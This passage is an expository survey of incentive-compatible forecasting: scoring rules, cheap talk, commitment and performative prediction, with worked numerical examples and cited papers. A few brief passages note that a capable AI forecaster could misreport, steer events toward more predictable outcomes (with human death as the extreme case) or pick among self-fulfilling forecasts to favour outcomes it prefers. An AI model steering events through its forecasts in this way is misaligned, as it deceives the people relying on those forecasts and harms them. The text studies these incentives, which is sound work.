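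So G needs to bend sharply only near the thresholds, and most sharply where a wrong decision quickly becomes expensive. With k = 400 everywhere, the mayor pays about 33 per forecast before any deduction. If the curve bends just as sharply between 0.45 and 0.55 but is almost straight elsewhere, she gets the same protection against an error of 1 and pays only about 9. An honest forecast saves her 12.5, so it is now worth asking for one. But a forecaster whose belief lies outside that band has little reason to report it precisely.

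All this depends on δ being small. Boutilier argues that a company's strategy officer will always have some idea of what a division head stands to gain from a new product. That is plausible, but he has no data on how accurate such ideas are, and knowing that someone wants a project is much easier than knowing how much they want it. His bounds are consistent with the impossibility result of Wüthrich, York and Parkes, since larger payments make the lies smaller but never eliminate them.

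### Hiding or softening the decision rule

The mayor can weaken the forecaster's incentive to lie by keeping her threshold secret, even if she doesn't know his stake. In the earlier example, where he thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, he added 0.025 to his reports in that range. If the true threshold is 0.5, she chooses the wrong venue only when his belief is between 0.475 and 0.5. If all beliefs are equally likely, she loses an average of about 0.03 per forecast, compared with 0.5 when he knows the threshold and she deducts nothing.

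But secrecy is hard to keep. Anyone who knows the price of the hall and the damage rain would do can work out the mayor's threshold, and her past decisions also reveal it. Boutilier points out that a forecaster who is confident enough about where the threshold is will still lie when his true estimate is near it. The mayor also can't correct his inflated reports without knowing his stake.

A principal can create real uncertainty about her decision by choosing partly at random. Under the softmax rule, she takes each decision with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the payoff she expects from that decision given the report. A larger λ makes her favour the better decision more strongly. With λ = 0.2, the mayor rents the hall half the time after a report of 0.5, 88% of the time after 0.6 and 98% of the time after 0.7. The forecaster's gain therefore rises smoothly with his report instead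 of jumping.

Boutilier says this can make honesty optimal if G bends sharply enough to outweigh the rise in the forecaster's gain. That would hold if G were robust in his unsquared sense, but strong convexity is not enough. Under the quadratic score, the loss from a small exaggeration is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain is proportional to its size, so the forecaster always benefits from exaggerating a little. With a stake of 4 and k = 400, the forecaster overstates the chance of rain by up to 0.025.

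Randomising also makes the mayor's decisions worse. After a report of 0.6 she holds the ceremony in the park 12% of the time, although she expects that to leave her 10 worse off than the hall. Averaged over all beliefs, she loses about 0.4 per forecast by randomising, nearly as much as she loses from the lies under a known threshold. A higher λ would reduce these mistakes but strengthen the incentive to lie. Randomising is more useful when the principal sees only the outcome of the decision she takes, because it lets her test every forecast. Boutilier also suggests that the principal rule out some decisions in advance, which may lose her little and leaves the forecaster fewer decisions to steer her towards.

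### Advice without payment

Many principals can't pay their advisers by results. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) found that very small penalties for lying change little. As the penalties shrink, its model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

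The weather forecaster would then have nothing useful to tell the mayor. If any message persuaded her to rent the hall, he would send it regardless of what he believed, so she would learn to ignore him. An adviser whose interests partly match the principal's can convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, in equilibrium, such an adviser reveals only which of several intervals his information lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects the proof that these equilibria exist and confirms the theorem.

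Suppose a town council sets spending on flood defences on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants spending to equal the probability p of a flood. Only its engineer knows p, and before hearing from him the council considers every value of p equally likely. The engineer wants spending of p + c, where his bias c is 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between actual spending and the level it wants.

An engineer who believed the probability was 0.4 would report 0.5 if the council took his numbers at face value. If the council subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, he would report 0.6. No rule for interpreting exact numbers is stable, because he always wants the council to think the probability is a little higher than he believes it is.

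Now let him say only "low" or "high", with the split at t. The council responds to each message with the average probability it implies, t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". An engineer whose belief is exactly t must be indifferent between them, so his preferred spending, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two:

t + 0.1 = (2t + 1)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

The council therefore spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An engineer who believes 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he says "low". One who believes 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so he says "high". Neither gains by lying, because the only available exaggeration, saying "high" instead of "low", is too large.

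Three messages would not work. By the same reasoning, each interval must be 4c, here 0.4, longer than the one below it. The three intervals would have lengths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the general thresholds, which allow at most two messages for any bias from 1/12 up to 1/4. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the engineer can't convey anything.

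The two messages reduce the council's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. But cheap talk always has another equilibrium, in which the engineer chooses his message at random and the council ignores it. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the principal does better in this equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are closer.

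Language models given the adviser's role reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, told eight models the true state, their bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for a message. The models typically reported the state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With a bias of 0.12, the messages of the seven models that reliably followed the required format carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. In laboratory studies, people also often reveal more than the theory predicts.

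This is weak evidence of honesty. The simulated reader had learned how each model's messages related to the truth, so it could correct for their exaggeration, and vaguer messages would only have lowered the models' payoffs. When the experimenters told the models how many intervals to use, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other models almost never did. The experiment does not show what the capable models would do if vaguer messages raised their payoffs.

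Human readers may not discount advice so carefully. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered exam questions, read an AI analysis and then revised their answers. Of the explanations the researchers coded, 58.9% involved deferring to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

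### Binding promises

Both the council and the engineer could do better if one of them could make a binding promise. If the council promises to let the engineer decide, he spends p + 0.1, and the council's loss is 0.01. In this example, delegation is better for the council than cheap talk whenever the bias is small enough for messages to convey any information. A spending cap of 0.9 would improve the result slightly.

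The promise has to bind because the engineer's choice reveals his belief. Once he has proposed 0.5, the council knows that p is 0.4 and wants to cut the budget. If he expects that, he will propose more, and the arrangement becomes cheap talk. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that any disagreement makes the principal willing to override the adviser when decisions lie on a continuous scale like this one, but that a principal choosing among separate options can be content to follow a recommendation despite some disagreement.

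A continuing relationship can partly replace a promise, because the principal can reward honest advice with concessions in later decisions. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the repeated version of Crawford and Sobel's example. If the principal and adviser can renegotiate any punishment that would hurt them both, the principal's best result gets worse as the adviser's bias grows, but it stays better than the result with no communication, however large the bias.

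The engineer could instead commit in advance to reporting p exactly. Bayesian persuasion, a model Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, covers this kind of commitment. In it, the sender chooses in advance what to investigate and commits to disclosing the result. If the council draws correct inferences, it spends the same amount on average whatever policy the engineer chooses, so vagueness would make spending less accurate without raising his average budget. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that full disclosure is also the sender's best single message to a principal who reacts too little to new information.

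| Arrangement (bias 0.1) | Council's average loss | Engineer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The council ignores the engineer | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The engineer decides | 0.010 | 0 |
| The engineer commits to honesty | 0 | 0.010 |

Commitment doesn't produce honesty when the adviser wants one decision as often as possible. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the weather forecaster can find out the next day's weather for certain. He commits to reporting 0.5 before every wet day and before three in seven dry days, and 0 before the rest. Over 100 days, he reports 0.5 before 30 wet days and 30 dry ones, so the mayor is right to read the report as a 50% chance of rain, and she rents the hall. She rents it on 60 days, when honest reports would have led her to rent it on only 30. Her average cost is 30, the same as if she had always used the park without asking him,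 and honest reports would have cut it to half that.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that, even without a contract, a sender who chooses which test results to disclose can sometimes achieve the same outcome as he would with this kind of commitment, as long as disclosing nothing would lead to the decision he likes least.

The forecaster's reports are also perfectly calibrated, so events he gives a 50% chance happen half the time, and likewise for every other probability he gives. A good calibration record is therefore no evidence that a forecaster with a stake is telling all he knows. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a forecaster whose readers take his numbers at face value as long as his average calibration error stays within a limit. If the limit is zero, the problem is ordinary Bayesian persuasion. If some error is allowed and the forecaster cares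 only about how readers respond, his best policy can be to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones while staying calibrated in between. In the mayor's case, an average error of 0.02 would let the forecaster send her to the hall on 64 days out of 100, leaving her worse off than if she had ignored him.

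## Forecasts that change what they predict

The forecasters in the last two sections misreported because they wanted something besides a good score. A forecaster who cares only about the score will also misreport if announcing the forecast changes the chance of the event.

Suppose a government asks a forecaster for the chance of a petrol shortage next week and publishes the answer. If the figure is high, drivers fill their tanks early, and a shortage becomes more likely. Machine learning researchers call such a forecast performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it, and credits Perdomo and colleagues with applying the idea to predictive models in 2020.

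### Reaction functions and fixed points

The reaction function f gives the probability f(r) that the event occurs after the forecaster announces r. If the forecast has no influence, f is flat. If f rises with r, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, as with the petrol shortage. If f falls, the forecast is partly self-defeating, as when a warning of an epidemic leads people to take precautions. The forecaster knows f, but the principal does not. The forecaster's belief therefore depends on its own report, so f(r) replaces p in the earlier formulas.

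A report r is accurate once announced if f(r) = r, which makes it a fixed point of f. On a graph, it lies where f crosses the diagonal. A continuous reaction function must cross the diagonal at least once. According to Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used this kind of argument in 1954 against the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. If the slope of f is always less than 1 in absolute value, there is exactly one crossing. Steeper functions can have several, as discussed in the next section.

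If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij, gives an example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge in infections exceeds 0.5. A surge is certain unless they do, and distancing always prevents it. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because a surge always follows a forecast of 0.5 or less and never follows a higher one.

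Little is known about how steep real reaction functions are. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) considers prediction markets, where traders bet on events such as elections and the prices serve as public probabilities. A candidate's rising price might attract donors, or it might persuade supporters that they don't need to vote. But donors and journalists also follow polls and other news, and the paper calls the size of the prices' own effect an open empirical question.

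### A forecaster who wants only a good score

Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is

f(r) = 0.6 + s(r − 0.6),

where s measures how strongly the public reacts. If the forecaster announces 0.6, the chance is 0.6. Each percentage point it adds to the report adds s points to the true chance. As long as s is less than 1, the only fixed point is 0.6.

The government pays by the quadratic score with k = 1. The expected score splits as before into a term for inaccuracy and a term for unpredictability:

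−[(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))].

The report now affects both terms, and the forecaster can accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a more predictable event. The report that maximises the whole expression is called performatively optimal.

| s | Report r | True chance f(r) | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.0007 | 0.2386 | −0.2393 |
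| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.620 | 0.0064 | 0.2356 | −0.2420 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | −0.2200 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | −0.2000 |

Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the best report for small s:

r = 0.6 + 0.1s/(1 − 2s).

For s = 0.2 the best report is about 0.633, and the true chance is then about 0.607. The best report reaches 1 when s is 4/9 and stays there for larger values. At s = 0.5 the forecaster announces that a shortage is certain. The announcement raises the chance of a shortage from 0.6 to only 0.8, so the forecast is wrong by 0.2, although a report of 0.6 would have been exactly right.

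A government that knew s could correct for some of this. With s = 0.2, the fixed point is 0.75r + 0.125 whenever the report lies strictly between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5 it couldn't, because the forecaster would report 1 for every fixed point above 0.5 and 0 for every fixed point below it. The government would learn only whether a shortage was more likely than not.

Raising k, which made the mayor's weather forecaster more honest, doesn't help here. A larger k multiplies the penalty for inaccuracy and the reward for predictability by the same number, so the best report doesn't change.

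The forecaster does not particularly want a shortage. If the fixed point were 0.4, the forecaster would understate the risk and make a shortage less likely. If the public reacted in the opposite direction, with s = −0.2, the forecaster's best report would be about 0.586 and the true chance of a shortage would be about 0.603. So a forecaster who expects an epidemic, and knows that warnings reduce infections, may gain by warning too little.

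*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a highly capable AI system forecasting under such a score could gain by making inflation, crime or health more predictable, whether or not people benefited. Dead people are easier to predict than living ones, so in the worst case this incentive could threaten human survival.

### The stake inside the score

The score itself gives the forecaster a stake in the event, and the report can now influence that event. A forecaster who has reported 0.6 scores −0.16 if the shortage happens and −0.36 if it doesn't, so it is 0.2 better off with a shortage. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post that preceded the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, compares this forecaster to a trader who already owns many securities that pay out if the event happens. If buying a few more makes the event more likely, the trader may buy them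 at a loss to raise the value of the ones they already own.

The government can't remove the stake by deducting it from the payment, as the mayor did. If it deducted the whole difference between the two scores, it would pay the same whether or not the shortage happened, and the forecaster would earn nothing for accuracy. It could charge a fixed 0.2 if the shortage happens, which cancels the stake at a report of 0.6 and makes that report optimal when s is less than 0.5. But to choose that charge, the government would already have to know that the answer is 0.6.

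The curve G from the first section shows that every strictly proper score has this problem. G(r) is the expected score of an honest forecaster, and a report r earns the height at f(r) of the tangent to the curve at r:

G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r).

A small increase in the report changes this at the rate

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + G′(r)f′(r).

At a fixed point the first part is zero, because a tiny inaccuracy barely lowers the expected score, so only the second part remains. G′(r) is the forecaster's stake, the difference between the scores when the event happens and when it doesn't, and f′(r) is the forecaster's influence. Unless the stake or the influence is zero, the forecaster gains by moving away from the fixed point.

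With the quadratic score, the stake is zero only at a report of exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such coincidences almost never occur if the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random, with no single combination of value and slope having positive probability. Then, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and optimal. The assumption excludes events such as the weather, which the forecast doesn't influence at all, and the theorem doesn't show how large the errors are.

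They also show that a unique fixed point and a muted public reaction don't guarantee honesty. For any strictly proper score and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function that has no other fixed point and a slope below 1, but under which some other report scores better. Under this function, announcing any report makes it nearly accurate. With s = 0.9, for instance, a report of 1 makes the shortage 96% likely. The forecast is off by only 0.04, and its expected score is −0.04, compared with −0.24 for reporting 0.6. The principal gets a nearly accurate forecast, but the forecast itself has made the shortage far more likely.

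### How large the errors can be

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two parts of the rate must cancel, so

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

The error is therefore the forecaster's influence times its stake, divided by how sharply G bends. If the slope of the reaction function never exceeds s in size, Oesterheld and colleagues obtain the bound

|r − f(r)| ≤ s|G′(r)|/G″(r),

which also covers reports of 0 and 1. When s is less than 1, the distance from the report to the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − s) times as large.

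For the quadratic score, the bound is s|r − ½|. In the example with s = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 0.133 = 0.027, which is exactly the error. A principal who knows roughly how strongly people react can apply the bound after seeing the report. If s is at most 0.2, a report of 0.55 is within 0.01 of the truth, while a report of 0.95 could be off by 0.09.

The logarithmic score does better in the worst case. Its bound, s · r(1 − r)|log(r/(1 − r))|, never exceeds about 0.22s, compared with 0.5s for the quadratic score. In the petrol example with s = 0.5, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.82 and the true chance is about 0.71. The heavy penalty for misplaced certainty keeps the forecaster from reporting that a shortage is certain.

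To see how large errors are when there are more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under the quadratic score. In each run, the true probabilities were an average of five randomly drawn probability distributions, weighted by the reported probabilities. They stopped 52 of the 1,000 runs because the computer had not found the best report within two minutes, leaving 948.

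The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported and true probabilities. Its mean was 0.100, and its quartiles were 0.042, 0.076 and 0.138. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an error of about 0.1. The best reports were further from the fixed points, at an average distance of 0.152.

Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence (correlation 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances (correlation 0.41). The bound based only on influence exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.06 for the version that also uses the report.

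These results describe forecasters with a great deal of influence. The line fitted to the errors implies an average slope of about 0.56, and few public forecasts are likely to move events that much. The simulations show that ordinary reaction functions can produce substantial errors, but not how often such errors occur in practice.

### Scores designed for forecasters with influence

The formula for the error suggests a remedy, which is to choose a curve G that bends sharply compared with its slope. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve,

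G(r) = e^(Kr)/K.

Its slope is e^(Kr) and its second derivative is Ke^(Kr), so their ratio is 1/K at every report. The error is at most s/K, and the principal can make it as small as she likes by raising K. To keep the error within 0.01 when s = 0.2, she needs K = 20. In the petrol example, the forecaster then reports 0.6125 and the true chance is 0.6025.

Under this score, the forecaster gains if the shortage happens, whatever it has reported. The government can reverse this by using the mirror image of the curve. The forecaster then reports 0.5875, and the chance of a shortage falls slightly, to 0.5975. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the general point that a principal can find a strictly proper score that favours either outcome.

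But exponential scores reward accuracy very unevenly. A small misreport lowers the expected score in proportion to the second derivative of G, so with K = 20 a misreport near 0.75 lowers it about 22,000 times as much as one of the same size near 0.25. With s = 0.5, the same accuracy requires K = 50, and the ratio rises to about 72 billion. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained on such a score might forecast much worse where errors barely lowered its score.

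No other score avoids this. To keep the error below a limit ε for every reaction function with slopes up to s, the second derivative of G has to be at least roughly s/ε times G's slope, so the slope grows at least exponentially. The researchers prove a precise version of this and show that the unevenness appears even for reports between one quarter and three quarters, not just near 0 and 1.

With three outcomes, even very uneven scores can't make the error arbitrarily small. A report is a point in a triangle, and an honest forecaster's expected score, G, is a surface above the triangle that curves upwards. Suppose the public reacts in such a way that moving the report along a contour of G shifts the true probabilities to where G is higher. The shift raises the forecaster's expected score, but misreporting lowers it. The loss from misreporting is smaller where the contour is straighter, because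 the tangent plane at the report is level along a straight contour. Some contour has to enclose a sizeable circle in the middle of the triangle, and it can't curve tightly all the way round, so somewhere on it the forecaster can raise its expected score by misreporting.

For small s, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to s. But the proven lower bound on that error is only about 0.013s, whereas the bound for the quadratic score with three outcomes is about 0.82s. The theorem therefore leaves open how much a principal could improve on the quadratic score.

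### Audits

A principal may be able to check a forecast against something other than the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, by Alan Chan, gives the example of a financial institution that misreports a key economic figure. Investigators could subpoena its documents and fine it. In Chan's model, the expected fine grows with the gap between the report and the event's probability before the forecast.

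One of Chan's two reaction functions is the one in the petrol example, with p = 0.6. Suppose the forecaster still earns the quadratic score but expects to pay a fine of c(r − 0.6)². Its best report is then

r = 0.6 + 0.1s/(1 + c − 2s).

With s = 0.2, setting c = 1 lowers the best report from 0.633 to 0.6125, and setting c = 10 lowers it to about 0.602. No fine makes 0.6 optimal, because the fine and the loss of accuracy are both negligible for a tiny misreport.

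Chan solves this by replacing the score with a flat fee and keeping the fine. The forecaster then has no stake in whether the event happens, and its report affects only the fine, so it reports p. This works for any size of fine and any reaction function.

But the fine has to depend on how far the forecast is from the true p, which is what the principal wanted the forecaster to tell her. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm. An audit is most credible when a human forecaster has left records of what she believed.

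The rule may also elicit the wrong number. Chan's other reaction function describes elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite has a 90% chance before any forecast, announcing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%. The flat fee and fine still make 90% the best report, although announcing it makes it inaccurate.

### Scoring only the inaccuracy

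A score based on a single outcome can't reward accuracy without also rewarding some events over others. It penalises misreports only if G, an honest forecaster's expected score, is curved, because a flat G would give every report the same score. But if G is curved, an honest forecaster expects a higher score at some probabilities than at others. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggested that scoring forecasts in batches might avoid this problem.

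Boeken and colleagues' method drops the unpredictability term and penalises the forecaster only for inaccuracy. For the quadratic score, this penalty is (r − f(r))². The principal can't see f(r), but she can get an unbiased estimate of the penalty if at least two independent outcomes follow the same forecast.

Suppose the government publishes one figure for two distant towns with separate petrol supplies, and each town then has a shortage with probability f(r). Let y₁ and y₂ be the two outcomes. The penalty is

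(r − y₁)(r − y₂).

Each factor averages r − f(r). Because the outcomes are independent, the product averages (r − f(r))², with nothing left over for unpredictability. For n towns, of which a share m have shortages, the penalty is the average of this product over all pairs, which simplifies to the formula that Boeken and colleagues give:

(r − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The first term alone would be too large on average, because m differs from f(r) by chance, and the second term corrects for this. Without the second term, the forecaster would still be rewarded somewhat for predictability. With ten towns and s = 0.5, for example, the forecaster's best report would then be about 0.622.

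The table compares the honest report with a report of 1 when there are two towns and s = 0.5.

| Towns with a shortage | Penalty for reporting 0.6 | Chance after 0.6 | Penalty for reporting 1 | Chance after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| One | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0 | | 0.04 | |

A negative penalty is a payment to the forecaster. A report of 1 was better than a report of 0.6 by 0.04 under the ordinary quadratic score, but is worse by 0.04 under this one. For any s below 1, the average penalty for a report r is (1 − s)²(r − 0.6)², which is zero only when r is 0.6.

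Two outcomes are enough to make honesty optimal on average. More outcomes don't change the best report, but they make the penalty less noisy. With two towns, the penalty for an honest report of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.24. With s = 0.2, reporting 0.7 instead adds only 0.0064 to the average penalty. A risk-neutral forecaster will prefer 0.6, but a cautious one may choose a report that makes the payment less variable. With 46 towns, the standard deviation falls to about 0.007.

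### When outcomes repeat

The method suits forecasting systems that give many people or places the same probability. A hospital might assign hundreds of patients the same predicted risk of readmission, and nurses might then pay more attention to patients with a high predicted risk. Their attention changes the actual risk, but the hospital can observe how many patients in each group return. If staff make different decisions about patients with the same predicted risk, the hospital also has to group the outcomes by decision, with at least two outcomes in each group.

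A war or a national election has only one outcome. A government could repeat a forecast every week, but it could pool the results only if the public reacted the same way each time. Drivers who have queued for petrol because of a false alarm may ignore the next one.

The outcomes must also be independent. If the two towns share a depot and always run short together, y₁ and y₂ are equal and the penalty becomes (r − y)², the ordinary quadratic score. The forecaster then has the same reason to exaggerate as before. Weaker links between the towns restore part of that incentive, because the average penalty includes the covariance of the two outcomes, which the report may affect.

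There must also be at least one report that is accurate once announced. The social distancing example has none. A report of 0.5 gets the smallest average penalty, but the surge is certain once that report is announced. Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, and a later section examines this approach.

Dropping the unpredictability term also removes a reward for knowledge. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster reports 0.3 every day, and another finds out each day's weather in advance and reports 0 or 1. The ordinary quadratic score gives the first an average of −0.21 and the second 0. If the principal groups days by forecast and scores only inaccuracy, both get an average penalty of zero. She can fix this only by grouping days by information she can see herself, such as the season or the air pressure. The commenter who proposed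 batch scoring had the same worry and suggested letting the system learn in one mode and answer questions in another.

If several reports would be accurate once announced, each has an average penalty of zero, and the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one to another. Heitzig argues that the freedom to choose among them is dangerous, because a capable system could use it to steer events towards outcomes it favours.

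## Choosing among forecasts that come true once announced

A newspaper that prints the chance of a run on a bank may have more than one accurate figure to choose from. A run is unlikely if it prints a low figure, because depositors stay calm, but likely if it prints a high one, because they hurry to withdraw their savings. Either figure can be exactly right once readers have seen it, so a rule that rewards only accuracy lets the forecaster choose whether a run is likely.

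### The debate over public forecasts

Scholars first asked whether a public forecast could be accurate at all. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount Morgenstern's argument that it could not, because any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can foresee that too, and the reasoning never ends.

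The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described forecasts with the opposite effect. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his fictional example, the Last National Bank was sound until a rumour spread in 1932 that it was insolvent. Depositors who believed it rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. In a footnote, he called Morgenstern's kind of forecast a "suicidal prophecy".

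Merton was mainly concerned with racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Many of the excluded workers had no other way into the jobs, so some did break strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers almost disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers, so trusting them also led to behaviour that justified the trust.

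Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon (1954) answered Morgenstern by arguing that a continuous reaction function must cross the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices, and Simon studied elections in which polls sway voters. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several outcomes. If a continuous rule turns every possible forecast into a set of true probabilities, at least one forecast matches the probabilities it leads to.

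In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that the theorem can't apply to discrete things such as choices. He is right about a single policymaker who acts whenever a forecast passes 0.5, as in the social distancing example, where no accurate forecast exists. But a newspaper forecasts a probability, and if thousands of depositors each panic at a different figure, the actual probability can change almost smoothly with the forecast.

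Knowing that a fixed point exists is also of little use to a forecaster who can't find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

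*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster needs neither continuity nor knowledge of f if it can publish many forecasts and observe what follows. Some algorithms keep forecasts calibrated even when an adversary picks the outcomes, so they also work when the public reacts to the forecasts. The resulting forecasts may be random. In the social distancing example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 0.50, which a surge always follows, and 0.51, which a surge never follows. Each forecast is wrong, but the forecasts average about 0.5 and surges follow about half of them.

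### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which accurate forecasts are plentiful. After a newspaper announces r, the chance of a bank run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these is a fixed point. A smooth reaction function can have more than one fixed point only if its slope reaches 1 somewhere, so that raising the forecast by a point raises the true chance by at least a point. This can happen when people copy what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers". "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect from others, like drivers who avoid a road when they hear it will be busy. If everyone is a hermit, f falls as r rises, so a continuous f has exactly one fixed point.

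Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and updates its forecast in rounds. After publishing a forecast r, it uses the share of banks that then suffered a run, f(r), as its next forecast.

| First forecast | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.476 | 0.317 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| 0.59 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.519 | 0.135 |
| 0.61 | 0.612 | 0.627 | 0.670 | 0.858 |
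| 0.70 | 0.718 | 0.803 | 0.880 | 0.900 |

Refitting leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. It stays at 0.6 only if it starts exactly there. Near 0.1 the slope of f is 0.4, so each round shrinks the forecast's distance from 0.1 to about 40% of what it was. Near 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so the distance from 0.9 shrinks more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so each round increases any distance from 0.6 by more than a fifth.

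In this example, the choice of forecast affects the chance of a run far more than it affects the forecast's accuracy. Any figure the newspaper prints will be within about eight percentage points of the true chance, because the public's reaction moves the true chance close to that figure. But printing 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises the chance of a run by 80 percentage points.

Suppose the newspaper's owner has bet against the bank's shares. The owner can choose the higher forecast without giving up any expected score, unlike the weather forecaster who wanted the mayor to rent the hall. With k = 1, accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected quadratic score of −0.09, so even the smallest gain from a run would make the owner prefer 0.9. The newspaper's record would not reveal this motive, because nine in ten of the banks given that forecast would suffer runs. Merton described the same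 difficulty in 1948, writing that the prophet would cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

The score can also influence which fixed point the forecaster chooses. An honest forecaster's expected score G is a convex curve, so among several fixed points it is highest at either the lowest or the highest. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this gives even an accurate forecaster a strong incentive besides honesty. The exponential score from the previous section favours 0.9 and its mirror image favours 0.1, so by choosing between them, the designer also chooses whether the forecast leads to calm or panic.

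A forecaster who maximises the ordinary quadratic score would announce that a run was certain, even with no interest in the bank. Reporting a probability of 1 raises the chance of a run to 0.946, so the report is not a fixed point, but it gives the highest expected score, −0.054.

### Optimal and stable forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes performatively optimal forecasts from performatively stable ones. A stable forecast has the best expected score when the outcome probabilities it produces are held fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast of an event with probability f(r) is f(r), so r is performatively stable exactly when f(r) = r. In the bank example, the optimal forecast is 1, and 0.6 is among the stable forecasts even though refitting moves away from it.

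If the public reacts weakly, the two standards nearly agree, as they did for the petrol shortage with s = 0.2. In the bank example, the influence is so strong that Perdomo and colleagues' bound on the distance between the two standards is larger than 1, so it rules nothing out.

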